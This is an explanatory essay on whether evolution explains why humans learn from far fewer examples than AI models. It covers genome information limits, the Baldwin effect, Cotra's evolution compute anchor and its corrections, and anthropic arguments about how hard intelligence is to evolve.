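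Critics disagree with Spelke for different reasons. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in an individual. Reid (2024), in *The key to understanding core knowledge resides in the fetus*, thinks research has to start before birth. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, accept that some concepts are innate but consider Spelke's six systems too restrictive.

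Moore and Lewkowicz's objection matters most for explaining quick learning. An ability that appears at four months might be inborn and slow to mature, or the infant might have learned it by watching the world for four months. Infants could realistically learn at least some of these abilities, since networks can learn some intuitive physics from ordinary video, according to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025).

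### Which priors are inborn?

The strongest candidates for innate knowledge are object permanence and a rough sense of number, because chicks show both without the experience needed to learn them after hatching. In people, the evidence from newborns is stronger for a sense of number than for object permanence, which researchers have tested mostly in infants several months old. Chicks may also be a poor guide to people, because a chick has to follow its mother within a day or so of hatching, whereas a human infant has months to learn about objects before it can move around on its own.

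People clearly learn what keys, ladders and arrow keys do, since these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Infants also seem to learn much of what they know about using surfaces, as they can't reliably distinguish a cliff from a step they could walk down until about 18 months. Chicks need the right experience to recognize objects. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that they could recognize objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

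The experiments can't yet show whether people inherit or learn several of the assumptions that help them with new games. Infants start to group things by similarity at 3 to 5 months, but by then they have seen a great deal and could have learned to do it. The same uncertainty applies to the expectation that agents pursue goals and the tendency to investigate whatever stands out.

The evidence supports the evolutionary argument's claim that people bring strong priors to new tasks, but gives much weaker support to the claim that evolution supplied most of them. Several abilities that look inborn in a young animal can be learned from a few hours of varied views. Evolution may have contributed more by shaping how people learn than by giving them knowledge. Most of these experiments would not detect this, because they test what a learner expects or can do rather than how efficiently it learns.

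## How much of what evolution learned can a genome carry?

A human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the connections in a brain. So evolution can't literally have been humanity's pretraining. Pretraining sets a model's weights, and later training starts from them. A person inherits instructions for growing a brain that can learn, which are much shorter than a list of its connections would be.

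### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes 2 bits to store, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* allows a whole byte for each letter.) A model with 5 trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much.

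Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome with the wiring of the brain, which has about 100 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion connections. To record where one connection leads, one has to pick out a single cell among 100 billion, which takes about 37 bits. The whole list would need

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, but even that would be thousands of times too short.

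Very small animals have genomes large enough to specify every connection between their nerve cells. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. Worms from the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Much of the human genome may also do very little. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites an estimate that less than 15% of it is under detectable selection. That is less than about 110 megabytes, which has to cover the liver and bones as well as the brain. The rest could still hold a fair amount of information in total, even if selection on any one position is too weak to detect.

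### How quickly selection adds information

One bit is the information needed to rule out half the possibilities. The forum post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents with 16 children, two of whom survive to reproduce. Going from 16 to two means halving the number three times, so selection supplies at most 3 bits. If parents have four children and two reproduce, selection supplies at most 1 bit.

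The human lineage separated from that of chimpanzees roughly 300,000 generations ago. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 300,000 bits since then, or 37.5 kilobytes, about as much as 6,000 words of plain text. Those bits have to cover changes in upright walking, teeth, skin and diet as well as the brain. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, supposes for illustration that a tenth of the new information goes to the nervous system, which would leave 30,000 bits for everything that distinguishes a human brain from that of our common ancestor. By the same reasoning, 100 million generations of animals with brains could have accumulated about 10 million bits of brain design, or 1.25 megabytes.

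Sexual reproduction can raise the limit greatly. The physicist David MacKay showed this in 1999 with a simple model. Each genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

Suppose *G* is 10,000 and the bits start out random. Animals then have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of *G*. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors of one round of selection average 5,040 good bits, a gain of 40.

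Without sex, the population can't keep this up. Offspring are copies of their parents, so before long every animal descends from the same few ancestors, and further improvement has to wait for new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes. This combines good bits from different families and keeps the population varied, so later rounds of selection can also add a lot. The gain is then on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

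Worden considers this result irrelevant to real species because fitness doesn't add up in such a simple way. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, however good the others are. That is a strong objection for proteins and for organs with many interdependent parts, but a weaker one for traits that depend on many genes with small effects. Hledík and colleagues describe such traits as common, and they proved a more general limit:

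information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

*N* is the population size, and *C* measures how much fitness varies within the population. *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if there is only one parent. With a population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that at that rate selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. Strong selection adds less information for the same variation in fitness, and selection that changes direction can undo earlier gains.

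| Model | Most bits gained per generation | Most gained in 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each generation reproduces, no benefit from sex | 1 | 37.5 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, with the values above | 600 | 22.5 megabytes |
| MacKay, with 100 million useful bits | About 10,000 | 12.5 megabytes, all the model allows |

The true figure could lie almost anywhere below 22.5 megabytes. A 10-terabyte model is more than 400,000 times as large as even that maximum. Zador estimates that evolution has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals, but very little information from those lives could enter the genome. An animal may spend ten years learning where to find food, but its offspring inherit none of that knowledge, because selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. The amount those animals experienced is therefore a very poor guide to how much information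 a newborn inherits.

### What a short code can specify

Zador argues that the genome stores rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" can produce a grid of any size. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to repeat nearly the same small circuit many times, and the areas for sight and hearing have similar wiring. A description of one patch might therefore be enough to describe most of the cortex.

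A few genes could also specify a learning rule, which determines how connections change with use, or a reward signal, which determines which sensations are pleasant or painful. Genes that control timing could have large effects too. If nerve cells divide for longer before birth, the brain becomes bigger without any new design. Worden thinks that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in having more circuits, not different ones. In Patel's comparison with machines, evolution found the loss function and the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as a network's size. Each person still has to learn the equivalent of the weights from experience.

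Inherited rules and learning often work together. When rat pups first leave the nest, certain cells in their brains start to respond to particular places, forming a map. The tendency to form this map is inborn, but its contents depend on where the pup has been.

Zador also makes the stronger claim that most animal behavior is inborn. Deer mice raised by foster parents of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Inborn behavior has an evolutionary advantage because it doesn't take time to learn. A species born with 98% of its adult abilities will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, if the adults of both are equally capable. Learning is worth the delay only if it makes the adults more capable, for instance because their surroundings change too quickly for inherited behavior to fit.

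This explains how a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches, but it doesn't explain why people learn new things quickly. Zador's best examples are animals that depend little on learning, and he calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning.

### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Zador also suggests that a small genome may be an advantage. A code too short to record every detail has to rely on general rules, which may work better in new situations. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024).

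The researchers used a small network as the genome of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. The small network calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels, so it could generate all the large network's weights from far fewer numbers. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the process, 500 times for handwritten digits.

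| Task | Compression | Accuracy when first rebuilt | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. The large network still played the video game BeamRider nearly as well after being compressed about 3,500-fold, so a short code can carry a skill.

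The effects on later learning were mixed. On the photographs, a rebuilt network started at a higher level but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. A network built from the digit code learned to recognize clothing more slowly than one that started with random weights. But when a network had to learn to read house numbers, the code for photographs helped as much as copying all the original weights did, even though the code contained 92 times fewer values.

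Compression helped most with a simulated cheetah. Ordinary networks often learned to move it by tumbling or sliding on its back, while the compressed ones learned to run. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, both kinds of network did badly at first. The compressed ones then adapted much faster, because the ordinary ones had to unlearn their odd ways of moving, which didn't work well in the stronger gravity.

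The human genome would need about 600,000-fold compression, far more than in any of these experiments. The researchers also copied the results of training back into the code, which real genes don't allow. The result for the photographs matters most for the argument from evolution, because it shows that an inherited head start on one task need not make the learner any quicker. People's ability to adapt to new tasks requires more than many inborn skills.

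### Did evolution mainly provide good rewards?

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the most important things evolution found were the brain's reward functions, which determine what counts as success or failure for the learner. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* summarizes the idea. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the approval of others influence what people try and remember, so people may learn more from each experience. Such signals could also be simple enough to fit in a genome.

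Curiosity provides the best evidence that a better reward can make a task learnable. Standard learning programs do badly at games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57, which also received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari test. The test compared only final scores, so it doesn't show that Agent57 needed as little practice as a person.

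Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a related role for emotions in an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may act as part of a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that the last move was a mistake before the game ends. A reliable sense of this kind would give people an advantage in work where feedback comes late, which is where models still struggle. However, Sutskever was recalling a case he had read about, and it concerned making decisions, not learning a new skill.

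The researcher Steven Byrnes has written a lot about rewards in the brain but doesn't seem to think they explain most of the gap. He attributes it mainly to a learning method that nobody has discovered yet, in which the brain builds a model of the world and plans with it. The Agent57 result also weakens the idea that good rewards are very hard to reproduce, since engineers wrote a useful curiosity reward by hand. Social drives may be harder to reproduce because they probably depend on many details of how people live together.

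### How learning can guide evolution

Animals can't genetically pass on what they learn, but learning can affect which genes spread. In one form of this, called the Baldwin effect, behavior that animals once had to learn gradually becomes inborn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated the idea with a simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*.

Each organism had a network with 20 possible connections, and the network was useful only if all 20 were set correctly. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to set them. A network with 19 correct connections was no more useful than one with none, so selection could not favor networks that were partly correct.

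Each connection had a gene with three forms. One form made the connection, one left it out, and the third left it open for learning. At the start, half of the genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Each of the 1,000 organisms then tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and stopped if it found the right one. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeded on guess *g* as

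1 + 19 × (1 − *g* ÷ 1,000)

An organism born with the right network scored 20, one that found it on guess 500 scored 10.5, and one that never found it scored 1.

An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones has 2^10 = 1,024 settings to try, so 1,000 guesses give it about a 62% chance of success. One with 15 correct genes and five open ones has only 32 settings to try and will almost certainly succeed early. It therefore tends to have more offspring, who inherit its correct genes but not what it learned. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning in this way makes a partial set of the right genes valuable when it would otherwise be useless.

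The wrong genes soon disappeared from Hinton and Nowlan's population. Without learning, no population ever solved the problem. But Fontanari and Santos point out that many genes stayed open to learning, so the simulation showed only that selection favors the ability to learn. They reran it until every organism had the same genes. The complete solution became inborn in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate the chance of this happening without learning at about one in 10 million.

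In the other runs, at least one connection never became inborn. Once only two connections are open, an organism needs just four guesses on average, so being born with the answer gives it hardly any advantage. Selection may therefore tend not to build in what animals can learn quickly and safely. That would fit the finding that chicks expect from the start that hidden objects persist, but need experience to recognize a particular object.

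The Baldwin effect matters much less if evolution can reach the same result through small, useful steps. Fontanari and Santos think this is how complex organs evolved, and Hinton and Nowlan say nobody knows how often evolution faces problems as difficult as theirs. The effect also works only for things that stay the same over many generations. It could help make a fear of snakes inborn, but not knowledge of algebra.

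### Why can people learn mathematics and programming?

Sutskever raised this problem for the evolutionary explanation in the same interview, in November 2025. He accepts that evolution may have given people strong priors for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for this explanation. If people also learn these reliably from few examples, he argues, "people might have just better machine learning, period".

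Most people need years of school to reach basic algebra, but they still need far less practice than models do. Inborn knowledge of mathematics can't explain this difference.

People could be using older abilities for new purposes. Mathematics might draw on an inborn sense of number and space, and programming on language and planning. Worden similarly argues that if selection has had time for so little new design, language itself must rely mostly on abilities that other primates already had.

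Worden also uses the speed limit to reject the theory that a single sudden change made grammar possible less than 200,000 years ago. If 2^13 people were alive and the change required 24 bits to be right by luck, the chance of it appearing was 2^13 ÷ 2^24, or about one in 2,000. But this is the chance per generation, and over 8,000 generations the change would appear about four times on average. So even on Worden's figures, a small genetic change could have had a large effect on how people use older abilities.

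Reuse makes a new subject easier to begin, but it explains advanced work less convincingly. An inborn sense of number lets people tell large groups of dots from small ones, but it helps little with calculus.

Culture supplies much of what the genome can't. A student doesn't have to invent algebra, because other people worked it out over centuries and then found good ways to teach it. People also designed notation and programming languages to be easy to use. The 200 million words that a person hears or reads by adulthood come to 3.2 billion bits at 16 bits each. That is over 10,000 times the 300,000 bits that the simplest model allows for all genetic change since the split from chimpanzees, and about 18 times the maximum from Hledík and colleagues' formula. Much of what people hear is repetitive, but culture can probably still give one person more information than selection has added in all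 of human evolution.

But models learn from culture too, and they read far more of it than any person does. So while culture can explain how people came to have mathematics, it can't by itself explain why they need fewer examples than models do to learn it. Good teaching may account for some of the difference, because a teacher chooses the next problem to suit the student and explains what went wrong. Patel described researchers learning a way of thinking from a mentor without anyone setting up a scored exercise for each step.

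That leaves the possibility that evolution improved learning in general. A better way of learning from few examples would have helped animals find food in changing surroundings, and could later have helped people with algebra. This fits Sutskever's objection, because he doubts only that people rely on a complicated prior. He thinks current models lack some fundamental principle of learning, and he said he had ideas about it that he couldn't discuss.

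Such a principle would easily fit in a genome. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that the code for training a machine with human-level general intelligence might take only a few hundred lines. That is perhaps 15 kilobytes, not counting the software libraries it uses, which is less than even the simplest model allows the genome to have gained since the split from chimpanzees. Engineers might then be able to match what evolution achieved without reproducing most of its data. But a short recipe can still be very hard to find, just as a 20-digit code is short but almost impossible to guess. The search is much easier if each step toward the right recipe works a little better than the last, as it did for Hinton and Nowlan's organisms once they could learn.

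## What would it take to run evolution again?

The best-known estimate is that repeating the work of every nervous system in the history of life would take about 10^41 FLOP (arithmetic operations), 200 trillion times as much as the largest training run on record. Searching for a learning method the way evolution did would also require an environment that rewards general intelligence, and nobody knows how unusual Earth's was.

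### Where the estimate comes from

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the estimate in a 2020 report. It forecast when developers would be able to afford to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The report compared AI training with six biological quantities, or "anchors". The evolution anchor is

time since the first nervous systems × computation in all nervous systems at any moment

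Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the reasoning behind both factors. Nearly all animals have nerve cells, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16.

For the second factor, Cotra counted nematodes, a group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. Cotra took the middle figure, 10^21, and assumed that each worm performs 10^4 FLOP per second, or about 33 for each of the 302 nerve cells in *C. elegans*. All the worms together then perform 10^25 FLOP per second. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, add nearly as much, but people didn't exist for most of the period, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now. Multiplying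 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second gives 10^41 FLOP.

An earlier estimate counted nerve cells instead. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many nerve cells as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals. Simulating one nerve cell takes anywhere from 1 to 10^10 FLOP per second, depending on the detail. Over a billion years, 10^25 cells would then need between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's figure is slightly below the bottom of this range. (Shulman and Bostrom express the result as the speed needed to finish in a year. Their printed range starts at 10^31 FLOP per second, but their own inputs give 10^34.)

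### How many years of growth away is it?

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's worms would do that much computation in 50 seconds. Companies rarely publish these figures, so larger runs may exist. Nesov (2026) puts the training compute of the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Smaller runs can also produce leading models. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, though its largest ones may have used more.

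Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4, the number of years to the evolution anchor is

log(10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26)) ÷ log 5 = 14.3 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 20

Starting from Nesov's higher figure would save only about half a year. The growth rate matters much more.

| Growth per year | Basis | Years to 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
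| 6-fold | Top of Epoch AI's range | 18 |
| 5-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate | 20 |
| 4-fold | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 24 |
| 2.5-fold | Growth in new AI computing capacity | 36 |
| 2.2-fold | Nesov's projection for 2028 to 2031 | 41 |

There are good reasons to expect slower growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that only if developers devote a larger share of their chips to one run or run it for longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Nesov also expects a shortage of training data from 2027.

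Energy would be an even harder limit. Cotra puts the human brain at 10^15 FLOP per second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so that is 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Hardware that efficient would need 2 × 10^27 joules to reach 10^41 FLOP, about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the sun in 500 years. Unless chips become far more efficient than brains, no developer will repeat evolution's computation directly.

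### Should the surroundings count too?

Sempere thinks the anchor is too low because it covers only nerve cells. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a network, and simulated animals would need a simulated world, which natural evolution did not require.

The compute required depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Sempere estimates that the game Minecraft needs a computer running at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate that running one for the whole of evolution would add only 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But this covers only a single copy of the game, which could hardly support 10^21 worms.

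If engineers instead used as much compute to simulate the world as to simulate the nervous systems, the anchor would double to 2 × 10^41 FLOP. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square meters, so each 10-by-10-meter plot would get 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, enough to run four copies of Minecraft. That seems ample for large animals, but dividing the world's compute among the worms would give each only 10,000 FLOP per second. Giving every worm its own detailed world, at 10^11 FLOP per second, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP.

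The blogger Meandering Moose went much further and considered simulating every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as 10^10 people, times 10^28 atoms per person, times a factor of a million for everything else, times 10^16 seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, which is certainly too low, the total is 10^60 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom think intelligence would evolve more efficiently in an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning, instead of fast reflexes or good eyesight, than in one that closely copies nature. They also expect that engineers could test a simulated animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. Cotra expected the network to need more computation than its surroundings, since programs that play video games already used about as much computation as the games. These are plausible guesses, but nobody has evolved general intelligence in a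 simple world, so the extra computation needed could be anywhere from none to many orders of magnitude.

### A ceiling from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil bounded evolution's computation without counting animals. By a law of physics known as Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2

joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At Earth's surface this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The planet absorbs 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough to erase about 10^45 bits.

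Ahuja and Schmidt explain how Erdil converts this to FLOP. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems are 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the theoretical limit, and only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy is relevant to evolution. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which is 10,000 times the evolution anchor.

Ahuja and Schmidt then replace the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body, and get upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. These are slightly below Cotra's figure but hard to reconcile with the method. At the 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule calculated above, a billion years of Earth's energy comes to 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Erdil's allowance for unused energy reduces this to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45, close to Erdil's own result, so 10^45 seems a better ceiling than 10^40.

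This upper limit also applies only to what nature did. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

### How wasteful was natural selection?

The largest correction probably lowers the estimate, because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that a bigger brain uses more food and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have reliably been lethal before, and can get stuck on a design that an engineer would abandon. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use.

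Training by gradients avoids much of this waste. The training program calculates, for all the weights in a network at once, whether raising each one slightly would reduce the error. This takes about three times as much computation as running the network once. Testing a million weights one at a time would take a million runs. Evolution is more efficient than one-at-a-time testing because each animal carries many mutations and sex recombines them, but an animal's success still provides very little information about which of its genes helped.

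Gradients work only when small changes to the weights produce small changes in the error. An engineer can't use them directly to choose a brain's layout or its reward, which are the things evolution most likely put in the genome.

Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding evolution's inefficiencies could cut the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking five off the anchor leaves 10^36 FLOP, still far out of reach. Taking ten off leaves 10^31, which is about six years away at fivefold annual growth. Taking 25 off leaves 10^16, which a modern AI chip can do in under a minute. The last figure is clearly too optimistic, since no one has evolved a human-like mind with so little compute. Even so, the range is so wide that the anchor is little help in estimating when we could rerun evolution.

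### Searching over brain designs

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, objects instead that engineers would have to search among designs at least as varied as the ones evolution tried. Brains have tangled connections that run forwards and backwards, their cells follow more complicated rules than artificial neurons do, and their layout changes as an animal grows. Lin doubts that researchers know how to describe this range of designs.

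Lin doesn't estimate how much extra computation would be needed. If the search tried as many brains as evolution did, Cotra's total would already include the computation needed to run them. The greater danger is that the search would leave out the designs that matter, in which case more computation wouldn't help.

| Correction | Effect on the 10^41 estimate |
|---|---|
| One simple simulated world | None worth counting |
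| A detailed world for every worm | Up to 10^48 |
| Every atom simulated | Up to 10^60 or more |
| Limit on Earth's energy | Evolution itself used at most about 10^45 |
| Wider range of brain designs | Up, by an unknown amount |
| Avoiding natural selection's waste | Down, perhaps by 5 to 25 orders of magnitude |

### What the anchor bounds

Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in the forecast and treated it as a loose upper bound. If the methods people design are at least as efficient as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP should be enough to produce something as intelligent as a person, but the anchor doesn't show how much less would be enough. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a person's brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 years, and Grok 4's training used nearly 900 times as much. The computation a machine needs to learn like a person depends on how much of evolution's work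 its developers have to repeat. The range from one lifetime's computation to the evolution anchor spans 17 orders of magnitude.

A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* dismisses the approach because it could never have predicted the success of deep learning. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, equal to two seconds of the worms' activity. The objection is good if the anchor predicts what AI will need, but GPT-4's success doesn't conflict with an upper bound. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report, finds that removing the extreme anchors hardly changes her forecast. The forecast was too late mainly because training methods became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected an improvement of about 30%.

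The anchor also leaves out time. Each generation has to follow the last, so adding computers can't shorten the process indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that robots evolving in the real world might take millions of years to repeat important steps. Most importantly, the upper bound holds only if evolution would probably succeed a second time, which depends on whether Earth's conditions were special.

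### Predators, parasites and rivals

According to the evolutionary argument, human priors come from experience that was adversarial as well as vast. If gazelles become faster, slow cheetahs starve, and the next generation of gazelles faces faster cheetahs, whereas a winter doesn't get colder because an animal has grown thicker fur. Parasites also evolve around their hosts' defenses. Biologists call this mutual adaptation a Red Queen race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

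Rival humans may have been the most demanding opponents because they could change their behavior within a day. A person who learned to spot one kind of cheating would soon meet another. This rivalry keeps creating new problems without anyone designing them, and it rewards quick learning because genes can't change fast enough to keep up. Developers can imitate it by having programs compete with each other, as in AlphaStar's training.

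But competition doesn't automatically favor intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list the race between parasites and immune systems among the inefficiencies in how evolution produced intelligence, since better antibodies don't make an animal smarter. Old estimates from fossils suggest that brains hardly grew relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, and began to only after an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs. If that is right, well over 100 million years of fierce competition between predators and prey did little to increase intelligence. So if adversarial experience explains why people learn quickly, probably only particular kinds of competition matter, and rivalry among social animals is a better candidate than being hunted.

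### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 Richard Ngo asked how many environments would lead a sufficiently large network to general intelligence. Under what he called the easy paths hypothesis, many would do so through a series of small improvements, and a general learner would do far better in them than a narrow one. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and in most environments a learner gets stuck with a set of specialized skills.

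Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. Researchers once thought that a program would need general intelligence to play chess well, and later made similar assumptions about Go and StarCraft. In each case they got a narrow program instead. A network gets better at whatever earns a good score, and narrow tricks are usually the easier way to earn one.

Many circumstances may have helped people become generally intelligent. Ngo's list includes large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, competition for mates, a long childhood, the benefits of teaching, the need to notice when others break rules, nimble fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses. If all of these were needed together, engineers would struggle to design a substitute, especially since we don't know which ones mattered.

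Ngo also suggests a thought experiment in which an animal's brain has as many neurons as a human's but stays the same size and weight and uses no energy. The animal's body stays in its present form while its brain alone evolves for 100 million years. Ngo expects that most species would acquire new skills useful in their own habitats, but few would do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some animals are too solitary to benefit from language, some can't handle complex tools, and some might soon exploit their neighbors so well that more intelligence wouldn't help them.

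This separates the supply of brain cells from the demand for intelligence, which Cotra's estimate doesn't do. But it is an intuition rather than evidence, and someone who believes in easy paths to intelligence could expect more of the animals to succeed.

### Why our own success proves little

Earth's environment produced intelligence without anyone designing it, but this doesn't rule out that the task is very hard. To explain why, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence develops either on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it developed, so we would observe that evolution succeeded here however unlikely that was.

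Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, 1,000 people are created in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You would certainly be in one of those rooms after heads, but would have only a 1% chance of being in one after tails, so the probability of heads is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your own existence as evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you consider your room number. Your room number then favors heads by the same factor, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

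Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't help us decide whether intelligence is hard to evolve. The self-indication assumption favors easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, because there would be that many more planets with observers like us if intelligence evolved easily. No realistic evidence could outweigh such a factor. The self-indication assumption also makes us certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, if we give that idea any chance at all. Many people will find this hard to accept. Without the assumption, we have to look at what happened on Earth to judge how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

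### Clever animals outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, so evidence from distantly related animals is more informative.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognize themselves in a mirror.

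Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal was probably not extremely hard. This is the best evidence against the strongest versions of the hard paths hypothesis, but it leaves several possibilities open:

- Octopus or crow intelligence may work in a way that can't develop much further, as a chess program does.
- All these animals inherited nerve cells and many genes from the same ancestor, which may itself have been very lucky.
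- The same favorable event may have helped several of them. If the extinction of the dinosaurs made room for larger brains, the crow and the elephant benefited from it just as we did.
- No other living species has reached a human level, so there is no second example of the last step. People might have prevented one by taking over the role of tool user and driving other human species extinct.

### How many lucky steps were there?

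The timing of evolution offers another clue. Suppose intelligence required several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete *n* of them in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is

*f*^*n*

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so *f*, the fraction of that total that has passed, is about 0.8. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as ours. With 100 steps, hardly any would. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and that at most one has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The step from ape to human therefore probably didn't require a long series of lucky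 accidents.

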